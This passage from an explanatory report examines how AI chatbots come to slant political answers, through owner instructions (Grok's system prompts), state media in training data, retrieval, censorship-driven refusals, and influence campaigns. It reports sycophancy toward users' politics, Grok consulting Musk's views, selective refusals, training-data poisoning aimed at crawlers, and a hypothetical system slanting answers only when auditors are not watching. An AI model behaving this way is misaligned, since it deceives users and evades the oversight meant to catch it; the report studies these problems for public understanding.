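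X's own algorithm did not change feelings about the other party in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because it wasn't selecting posts for their hostility. A platform's owner could make the same kind of targeted change that Piccardi and colleagues made, and perhaps few users would complain. Three-quarters of their participants said the extension had not affected their experience, and the researchers found no clear change in how long people spent on X or how often they shared posts.

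### Whether noticing the slant protects people

Many people don't notice a slant, especially one they agree with. Jakesch and colleagues found that only 10% of people whose opinion matched the writing assistant's slant thought its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion went against it. If people could resist a slant once they noticed it, critics could largely defeat it by pointing it out.

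Bias was easier to notice in the political chatbots. Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of the people who used a slanted one recognised the bias, yet they were influenced about as much as the rest. This is weak evidence that noticing doesn't help, because only about a hundred people noticed, too few to reveal a modest benefit. They may also have noticed because their conversations were more slanted. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were influenced less on a few measures, but they may have differed from the others in many ways.

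A better test is to warn a random selection of people, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in their second experiment. They told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of participants who weren't told.

A warning did make a chatbot less persuasive in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). ChatGPT, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own party and saw evidence that Sam Altman had supported the other one. Their agreement with the mistaken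 belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale of 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points among people given no warning, a 28% smaller effect. Telling another group only that AI systems may be biased in general made no detectable difference.

The experiments differ in several ways, so it is uncertain why their results differ. A warning that a chatbot favours the other party may give people a motive to resist it, while a general warning gives them only a reason to be careful. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the stronger partisan warning wrote more and argued back more. People may also find it easier to argue with a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them than with suggestions that blend into their own sentences. An experiment that gave the same partisan warning to users of both kinds of tool could separate these explanations.

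Even the successful warning left nearly three-quarters of the effect in place. It also worked against a chatbot that was telling people what most experts believe, so an elite could use such warnings against independent chatbots. If its supporters heard often enough that one of these chatbots belonged to the other side, they would probably learn less from it, however accurate it was.

### Longer exposure and better-hidden slant

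No experiment has followed people through years of using a slanted assistant. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiments exchanged about five messages with the chatbot, and the researchers measured their opinions immediately afterwards. The experiment on X lasted seven weeks, but nobody can calculate the effect of ten years by multiplying the seven-week effect, because opinions might keep moving or might soon settle.

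There is a little evidence for each possibility. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. They changed their own answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and Wise and colleagues report that this repeated contact made people more biased over time. But few people have political loyalties at stake when they judge faces. On X, people who had used the algorithmic feed all along held much the same opinions as those who had just spent seven weeks on it, which would make sense if most of the shift came early. The two groups had originally chosen different feeds, though, so other differences between them may have affected the comparison.

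The experiments also can't reproduce a country in which nearly everyone uses the same assistant. Participants went back to friends who had not used the slanted tool and could contradict them. If the friends had all used it too, they might repeat the slant, and the total effect could be much larger than the experiments suggest. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility of one biased model swaying a whole population, but nobody has tested this.

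Widespread use would also change what there is to read. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that Meta's 2020 experiment could not measure how a ranking algorithm changes what people post. If a feed rewards anger, politicians may write angrier posts, and people with a chronological feed will see those posts too. Comparing the two groups would then understate the algorithm's influence. Once everyone used the same assistant, researchers would have no comparison group.

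The slants in these experiments were crude. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 86% of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested took the side the researchers had chosen. A superintelligence could slant perhaps one answer in fifty, on the few questions its owners cared about, and only for users who were unlikely to notice. The researchers knew what slant to look for because they had written the hidden instructions. Auditors of a superintelligent assistant would not know, and if the system could recognise their questions, it could answer them fairly and still mislead other users.

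## Audits of chatbot answers and their training data

A slant that auditors find in the answers of a chatbot in public use can have three causes. A designed slant is one that the developer, the operator or a government put there deliberately. An inherited slant comes from the text the model learned from, although nobody at the company wanted it. An accommodating slant is a tendency to agree with whatever each user seems to believe.

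A slant in a chatbot's answers shows that somebody is using the chatbot to influence people only if the slant is deliberate. But a government that controls its country's press can also benefit when a foreign company's chatbot picks up a slant from its training data, and audits from 2026 suggest that some governments already do.

### Government text in the training data

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this influence in six studies, mostly about China. They began with state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or curates, whichever outlet prints it. They compared this text, five words at a time, with the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large open collection of web text for training language models.

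About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That is roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. A model's training data on political subjects would contain more of this text than the average suggests, because up to 24% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched.

The researchers couldn't search the leading companies' training data, so they tested whether commercial models had memorised the text. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3, the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models produced the expected second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. A model that can finish such a phrase was very probably trained on it, perhaps many times, but that doesn't prove that the phrase affected the views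 in its answers.

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Waight and colleagues gave it additional pretraining on state-coordinated media, then asked it and the original model the same questions about Chinese politics. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in Chinese nearly 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the documents had no effect. The effect also appeared in other languages, especially those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

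CulturaX contains nearly 500 times as many matching documents as the experiment used, but they don't necessarily have 500 times the effect. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the researchers warn that models are more likely to be influenced by documents added recently. The same 6,400 documents would probably have had much less effect if they had been scattered through the original training. Llama 2 had also been trained mostly on English text, which may have made its Chinese answers unusually easy to change. The experiment shows that government text can slant a model, but it can't measure how much such text has slanted ChatGPT.

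### Different answers in Chinese and English

If commercial models had learned from state-coordinated media, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to commercial models in both languages. In a blinded comparison of paired answers, nine people rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of the pairs. The same pattern appeared with questions that real users had asked and with questions about Russia and North Korea, and it was stronger in larger models.

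Because the questions were the same, this comparison shows that changing the language changes the answer, but not that scripted news is the reason. Censors delete criticism of the government from the Chinese internet and many writers avoid writing it, so a model could learn a favourable tone from the remaining text without reading a scripted article. The English answers aren't a neutral standard either. Journalists who write in English often criticise the Chinese government, which may explain some of the difference.

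The widest of the six studies covered 37 countries in which one language dominates. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was very free, the answers differed little, and those in the local language were sometimes slightly less favourable. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries with a controlled press also tend to be poorer and may have less text online, and either difference could affect a model's answers. The experiment with Llama 2 makes control of the press a more plausible explanation, though it tested only Chinese text.

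The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers have since repeated the main ones on newer models. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion site, lists ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every newer model was still more pro-government in Chinese than in English about China's leaders and institutions. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and the favourability of the local answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse correlation. DeepSeek's model, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable to China in both languages.

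The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases, though this may be partly because the researchers gave them different instructions and let them write up to four times as much. Still, two years of rapid progress did not remove the slant. A superintelligence could presumably recognise scripted news and discount it, but its developers would have to want that and decide which governments' accounts to distrust.

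Someone who reads an article from a Chinese news agency can see who published it. If a chatbot repeats the article's claims in its own words, the reader may not know where they came from, which is why Hendrix (2026) used the word "launder" in the title of *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Governments script the news to influence their own citizens, and chatbots absorb it as a side effect. Now that this has been published in *Nature*, some governments may also start writing news to influence chatbots.

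### Languages with few other sources

A government can influence a model more easily in a language that has little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, extracted from FineWeb, another open collection that developers use for training. The researchers count public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as state media but separate them from outlets whose content a government controls.

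| Language | Pages from any state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |

Roughly one Uyghur page in ten therefore comes from an outlet controlled by a government, though not necessarily China's. Li and colleagues also classify the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as controlled, so the Uyghur total may include articles that contradict one another. The figures for Nynorsk and Māori show that a language can depend heavily on state media that the government doesn't control.

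State media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese-language pages, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different collections, and Li and colleagues counted pages on the state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for the government's text wherever it appeared, including on commercial sites that had reprinted it. The figures in the table may therefore miss a lot of scripted news in countries where private outlets have to carry it.

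Among English pages from state media in the dataset, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state media of every kind fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period. Multiplying the two shares shows that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in controlled outlets' share of state media pages after 2024 mainly to independent outlets starting to block the programs that collect web pages. They also applied outlets' 2025 classifications to every year, although some outlets' independence had changed.

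Publishers have good commercial reasons to keep AI companies from taking their work for free. A government that wants to spread its version of events has no reason to withhold its text, so that text becomes a larger share of what AI companies can still use. The remaining text in English is still enormous, but in Khmer or Belarusian, a ministry with a few dozen writers, or one AI system, might be able to supply a noticeable part of a model's training text in that language. Exiles and foreign broadcasters could try to do the same, and nobody has measured who would have more influence.

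### Which outlets chatbots retrieve and cite

Retrieval can bring a government's account into a chatbot's answer without any training. Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, and let them look up articles from the claimants' state media before answering. The models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles they had read. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English, and so aimed at foreigners.

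A Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had annexed it. A system that retrieves more of one side's articles will tend to take in more of that side's wording. Of the English articles the researchers compared, 215,984 came from outlets controlled by Russia and 4,066 from outlets controlled by Ukraine.

When the models could read all the claimants' articles together, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. Wikipedia can be wrong about a disputed border, so an answer that disagrees with it isn't always mistaken. The experiment is good causal evidence of how retrieval affects the models it tested, but those models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old, and Li and colleagues have not yet repeated it on newer ones.

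Commercial chatbots search a much wider range of sources. FDD (2026), a policy institute in Washington, argues that they often send readers to state media because these outlets are free to read, while many large Western outlets have paywalls and block AI companies' crawlers. Even without any special advantage, state media could appear often because some of these outlets are large and popular, so a fair test has to account for audience size.

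Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, made such a comparison in October. One dataset recorded which outlets were cited by five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, in answers to mostly English questions. State-controlled outlets received no more citations than their share of news traffic would predict. A second dataset came from a site where people try out AI search systems, and about 40% of its questions were in languages other than English. Together they covered seven systems.

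When people in the second set asked in their own country's language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. Suppose a country's state outlets attract 20% of its news traffic and a group of commercial outlets attracts another 20%. At the rates Carragher found, the state outlets would get about 20% of the citations and the commercial group about 12%. The advantage arises because the systems cite state outlets roughly in proportion to their traffic but cite large commercial outlets less than their traffic would suggest.

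When people asked in the local language, 16.7% of citations to a country's own outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Most of this difference comes from Russia and China. This is probably because search systems tend to favour pages in the language of the question, as Li and colleagues note. Someone who asks about Moscow in English may get pages from all over the world, whereas a question in Russian leads to news in which state outlets are prominent.

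Carragher could not rule out that people who asked in Russian asked about different things from those who asked in English. Russia and China supplied 58% of the citations in the analysis of local-language questions. When Carragher compared countries one at a time, state outlets got more citations than their traffic predicted in seven countries and fewer in three, a split that could easily be due to chance. Carragher treats these findings about AI as hypotheses that need longer studies. A citation doesn't show whether the chatbot's answer accepted the article's claims or criticised them.

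Carragher also found that, in the typical country, AI systems' citations were more concentrated on a few outlets than people's own reading was, by a factor ranging from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. This result applies to private owners as much as to governments. If readers came to rely on those citations, a ruler who wanted to capture the press would have fewer important outlets to buy, which lowers the price in Besley and Prat's model.

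The chatbots' rankings of outlets were more alike than popularity can explain. The typical correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.65, while a shared tendency to follow traffic would have produced only about 0.26. Carragher says consulting several chatbots would help because they differ in what they cite, but the similarity in their rankings makes a second chatbot a less independent check than it may seem.

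### What Chinese models refuse

A chatbot can also slant the public's view by refusing to answer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) examined refusals by ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community. It compared each model's responses to requests that differed only in a political detail, such as the country involved.

Models from Chinese developers refused otherwise identical requests much more often when the requests concerned China than when they concerned a foreign or fictional country. The models also refused requests for help with organising people more often than requests for help with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers were peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that Chinese censors similarly left a good deal of criticism online but removed posts that could help people act together.

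The models were less selective than the human censors, as they also refused some criticism that could hardly have led anyone to organise, even though they could distinguish it from criticism that might. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer that must answer to the state, as Chinese rules require, risks more by allowing too much than by blocking too much. When the questions were in Chinese, the models changed the subject more often than they refused outright, which a user is less likely to notice. Researchers can count the posts that censors delete, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal.

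This pattern looks designed, because ordinary caution would not make a model refuse requests about a rally in China more often than requests about the same rally elsewhere. But Liu and colleagues did not identify which stage of development produced it. Chinese and American models differ in their training text and engineering as well as in the laws their makers must obey, and the overall difference in their refusals depended on which models the researchers included. The gap between requests about China and those about other places also appeared in open-weight models, so some of the restrictions may remain when people abroad download them.

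### Answers that depend on who is asking

Most audits do not vary the user's identity. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026) used 7,500 conversations in which scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed that identity through small talk, asked about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and pressed twice for a direct answer.

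All six AI systems tended to agree with the user about pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on political topics is a policy and not an inability to take sides. The policies differed widely on abortion:

| System | Response to users' views on abortion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Answered and reflected the views of every kind of user |
| Google's Gemma | Declined to take a position with anyone |
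| Anthropic's Claude | Answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, without adopting their views |
| xAI's Grok | Moved towards conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers |

Five of the systems kept the same positions on climate change and Nazism for every user, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Grok also adjusted its answers on gun control to suit users who had revealed their politics but not mentioned guns. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while the newer Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. An audit of Grok's average position would have missed this change.

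Timoneda's design supports a causal conclusion because the users were otherwise identical. There is still some doubt about the measurements because two AI models scored the answers, though Timoneda checked their scores against human judgements. The findings also may not apply to real users, who may behave differently from scripted ones pressing for an answer.

Agreement of this kind, which AI researchers call sycophancy, can arise without anyone planning it. The people who compare answers in post-training tend to prefer the ones that agree with them, and training on those preferences makes the model more agreeable, including about politics. An elite that wanted everyone to accept one policy would gain little from a chatbot that agreed with both sides, and more from one that agreed only with supporters and gave opponents a refusal or a vague answer. An elite might instead want people to stay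 divided, as in Kunievsky's model, in which case a chatbot that confirmed everyone's opinions would serve it well.

### Why the answers rarely reveal the cause

If the tenant's chatbot keeps stressing that a rent cap would reduce the supply of housing, she can't tell why from the answer alone. A landlords' association might have paid the operator to add that claim to the system prompt. Property companies might own most of the newspapers in her language, which the model learned from. Or the chatbot might be tailoring its answer because she mentioned that she votes for a party that opposes rent caps.

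An auditor could begin by asking the question as several users. If the answer stayed the same, accommodation would be an unlikely explanation, though a chatbot that remembered years of conversations with the real tenant might treat her differently from an invented user. The auditor could then ask in another language. A slant that appeared in only one language would suggest that the model had inherited it, but companies can also set different rules for different languages. Timoneda cites an earlier audit in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and only 19% in English. Those refusals alone don't show whether Google had chosen stricter rules for Russian or whether its general rules had worked differently in that language.

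A sudden change between versions suggests a decision by the company, as with Grok, but it may also come from new training text whose effect on a particular topic the developers didn't foresee. Timoneda writes that developers disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually can't tell which step produced an answer. DeepSeek's favourable answers about China, in both English and Chinese, could come from its instructions, its training text, or both.

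Researchers can better identify where a slant came from when a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after post-training. A slant already present before post-training must have come from the earlier text, and one that appeared only afterwards came from the later training. Researchers can also add or remove training text themselves, as Waight and colleagues did. The companies with the largest audiences seldom allow either kind of test on their best models.

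The three causes can also combine. A government could flood the web with articles so that foreign models inherit its slant, and some campaigns already build websites for chatbots to find. The government would then have intended the slant, even though the developer had not. A company could also discover an inherited slant that suited its owners and choose not to correct it. An auditor would find no instruction to slant the answers, which would be the same as if nobody had noticed the problem. Proof that the company chose to leave the slant in place would have to come from inside it, from an employee or a record of its leaders' decision.

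## Documented cases of steering by owners, governments and covert campaigns

Outsiders seldom learn why a chatbot's answers lean one way. Elon Musk's popular chatbot Grok is a partial exception, with an unusually full record of its owner trying to steer it. Users have repeatedly found its hidden instructions, its maker xAI (now SpaceXAI) later began to publish them, and Musk complains in public about answers he dislikes.

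### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, users of Musk's platform X found an instruction for Grok to ignore search sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the finding. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), he said that an employee had made the change "because they thought it would help", and that xAI reversed it once users reported it. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, adds that Babuschkin called the change unapproved and blamed a former OpenAI employee. Outsiders couldn't check his account. If it is true, one employee could decide which evidence Grok ignored on a subject that mattered to its owner. Otherwise, the company was shifting the blame.

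For several hours one day in May, Grok repeatedly brought up the claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide, often in conversations about something else. An employee had added a warning about it to the system prompt without permission, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, and xAI soon disabled it. Nobody needed to extract the prompt this time because the answers were so obviously out of place. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

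Musk announced some of the later changes himself. In June, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. When reporters repeated the question under that prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. xAI also instructed it to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok cited the conservative Heritage Foundation in telling one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

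Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect, then brought it back on 15 July. PolitiFact concluded that Grok's training and the material it collects, some of it from X, had likely contributed to this behaviour too.

The clearest link between Musk's wishes and a particular answer came that same month. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reports that Grok afterwards answered the same question with low fertility rates, one of Musk's preoccupations.

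### How far the instructions moved the answers

The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially those about government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

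The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the slant in the public version came mainly from the system prompt, though 41 questions are a small sample and reporters had to recreate the older versions. The instructions also steered Grok imprecisely, since Musk wanted it to be less "woke" but its answers to a third of the questions moved in the opposite direction.

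### A model that looked up its owner's views

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, sometimes deferred to Musk without being told to. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (Willison 2025, *Grok*). Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". In another user's test, it looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison instead asked whom "one" should support, it ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

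Willison read the system prompt and found nothing about Musk's opinions. He guessed that the model had inferred whose opinion to consult from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that the model, having no opinion of its own, had looked for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI had already written that this was not the policy it wanted for "a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. In the meantime, xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

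If xAI's explanation is right, a model can learn to favour its owner without anyone at the company asking it to. That would suit a narrow elite, because there would be no order to discover. Users noticed Grok's favouritism only because it displayed its searches. If xAI had hidden them, users would have seen only a one-word answer.

### Grok in 2026

Later in 2025, Grok began praising Musk so lavishly that it ranked him above Isaac Newton and Jesus Christ. Musk blamed some of these answers on "adversarial prompting", meaning users had deliberately provoked them, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* agrees that this was part of the explanation. In August 2026, users wrote false accusations and threats against Musk in their X profiles and asked Grok to repeat the text word for word. Grok did so under its own name, which shows that Musk doesn't fully control its output.

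By 2026 xAI was advertising Grok's politics. In March a spokesperson called the new Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Musk praised it for answering "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, a question that ChatGPT and Claude answered "yes". Users also posted the chatbots' answers on whether Trump had been right to authorise an attack on Iran. Grok answered yes and ChatGPT no, while Gemini and Claude wouldn't choose. People picked these examples because they flattered Grok, so they are weak evidence of how it usually answers. Advertising a slant may still attract customers who want it.

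The advertising was also exaggerated. In June, The Washington Post scored several models' short answers to political questions. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Grok offered only a left-leaning argument 40% of the time and only a right-leaning one 33% of the time, so it still leaned slightly left on this test three years after its launch. *Grok promised bias-free chat. Then came the edits* (Lee, 2025) reports that Musk has blamed the internet text on which xAI trained the model, and a slant inherited this way is evidently hard to remove, even for an owner who wants to.

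A study in October appeared to find the opposite. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used the interface meant for software developers and told the models not to hedge. The ordinary apps refused the same question, and OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get past the apps' refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

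Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, but Grok made no choice in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Grok's preference for Republicans therefore seems to have come mostly from its searches and the pages they returned. With search on, Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and X in 41%. The sample is small, but the result fits the Times test, in which Grok's slant also came from outside the trained model.

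The researchers couldn't determine whether anyone at the company had intended this. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. The hidden text may be harmless, such as directions for using the search tool, but it shows that a published system prompt may not include all the text a model receives.

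### What China and the United States require

Musk can change only his own chatbot, whereas a government can make demands of every company in its territory. Under rules in force since August 2023, anyone offering a chatbot to the public in China must ensure that its output upholds "core socialist values" and does not incite people to subvert the state. If the service could influence opinion or mobilise people, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, which includes questions about China's political system. A developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers about politics, because a chatbot that refused the whole subject would not meet the standard.

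China's government justifies its AI rules on grounds of national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, and the rules also prohibit discrimination and false information. Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy, and other critics say the rules extend the country's internet censorship to AI. Chinese models refuse requests about China more readily than requests about other countries, which supports the critics' view.

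In the United States, Trump signed an order in July 2025 called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Those models must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and their developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users can readily see them. The order's stated reason was that developers had let ideology override accuracy. Its examples included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders.

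The order names only one ideology as a threat, "diversity, equity and inclusion", a phrase for policies meant to help disadvantaged groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, argues that the government is using its purchasing power to push companies towards its own opinions. This could also affect users outside government, because a company might change its main model instead of maintaining a separate one for federal customers.

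Guidance issued in December 2025 was milder than some critics had feared. It told agencies to obtain documents about how a vendor had built and tested its model, and to give users a way to report biased answers, but it did not prescribe a political test. The order also allows a vendor to comply partly by disclosing its system prompt, which would make hidden steering harder. There is little sign so far that the order has changed the models most people use. In the Post's test, almost a year after the order, the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in response to 80% of the questions.

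The two governments' powers are very different. An American who dislikes what the government has asked of one chatbot can use another that has no federal contract, while every chatbot that a company may lawfully offer to the Chinese public must meet the same requirements. But both governments claim to protect the truth, and in both countries officials judge whether a company has complied. How the American arrangement works in practice depends heavily on who those officials are and on whether courts would stop them from cancelling contracts over answers they disliked. The Pentagon has already put pressure on one supplier that refused its terms, Anthropic, in a dispute over military uses.

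### Producing propaganda and finding it an audience

A government has no legal power over chatbots or newspapers abroad, so it may try to influence foreigners covertly. To do this, it has to produce material and get people to read it. AI has made the material much cheaper to write but has helped less with finding readers.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT. The operators of the Iranian campaign used it to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering them to editors. About a dozen real outlets published nearly 100 of the articles under the names of seven journalists who did not exist. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators seem to have been a commercial firm working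 for hire, and that X's settings showed that the account of at least one of the invented journalists was based in Iran.

The Russian campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators set up a research organisation called the Social Research Center and recruited local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports for its website. OpenAI believes that these employees worked in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI rated the campaign five out of six for impact, higher than any campaign it had rated before, because politicians in several countries had apparently commented on its material.

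*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that human employees wrote much of what the centre published. The operators used AI to write internal reports and forge leaked documents. So the most successful campaign that OpenAI has exposed still depended on people, but not on their loyalty. The Russians only had to pay ordinary wages and lie about who the employer was, whereas La Boétie's tyrant had to give his helpers a share of the profits.

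OpenAI's report is valuable because the company could read what the operators typed, including their boasts to their superiors. The operators had asked ChatGPT to find events in Latin America that they could claim credit for, though they had played no part in them. But a developer sees only its own customers, so it can't report on a campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. It also chooses which cases to publish, and each published case makes it look vigilant.

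### Writing for chatbots instead of people

A campaign that can't attract readers may still reach people through chatbots if its text gets into the chatbots' training data or search results. The best-known suspected example is a network of Russian propaganda sites, also called the Pravda network, that the French agency Viginum exposed in February 2024 and named Portal Kombat. The sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Russian social media accounts into dozens of languages, and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Very few people visit them, so some researchers suspect they are aimed at the programs that collect text for AI companies.

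NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, every chatbot received a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

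In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported far lower figures. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was doubtful. These mentions appeared mainly where reliable outlets had not covered the claim. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had used whatever sources were available, and that the network had not successfully manipulated them.

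The disagreement is partly about what to measure. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and in two-thirds of its questions the user had already accepted the claim or wanted to spread it. Its result therefore shows that chatbots could fail badly on such questions, but it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user encounters Russian propaganda. The lower figures are more relevant to everyday use but came from a small set of questions in English.

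The explanation about missing sources is also less reassuring than it sounds, because propagandists can create the gap themselves. Someone who invents a story about a small town is the only source on it for a day or two. Reliable outlets can't rebut every invention, and in a language with few independent outlets they may never try. In that case it makes little practical difference whether the chatbot was manipulated or just lacked better sources.

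Campaigns can also steer chatbots' answers openly and lawfully. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that before the American midterm elections, strategists began putting more of their candidates' material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. This may simply help voters find accurate information, but candidates with large staffs can publish much more of this material.

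### GoLaxy and the forecast of AI swarms

Documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy suggest how governments might also automate distribution. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described them in *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act* (2025). The documents set out a system that monitors social media, profiles individuals and writes posts to suit them, and that could publish those posts through realistic fake accounts. Goldstein and Benson say the company had used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and had collected information on at least 117 members of the US Congress.

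GoLaxy, which has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, denied running such a network. Files of this kind are good evidence of what a company wanted to build and sell, but weaker evidence of what it had working, because firms exaggerate to customers. Nobody has published proof that GoLaxy ran a campaign against Americans or that its profiles made its messages more persuasive.

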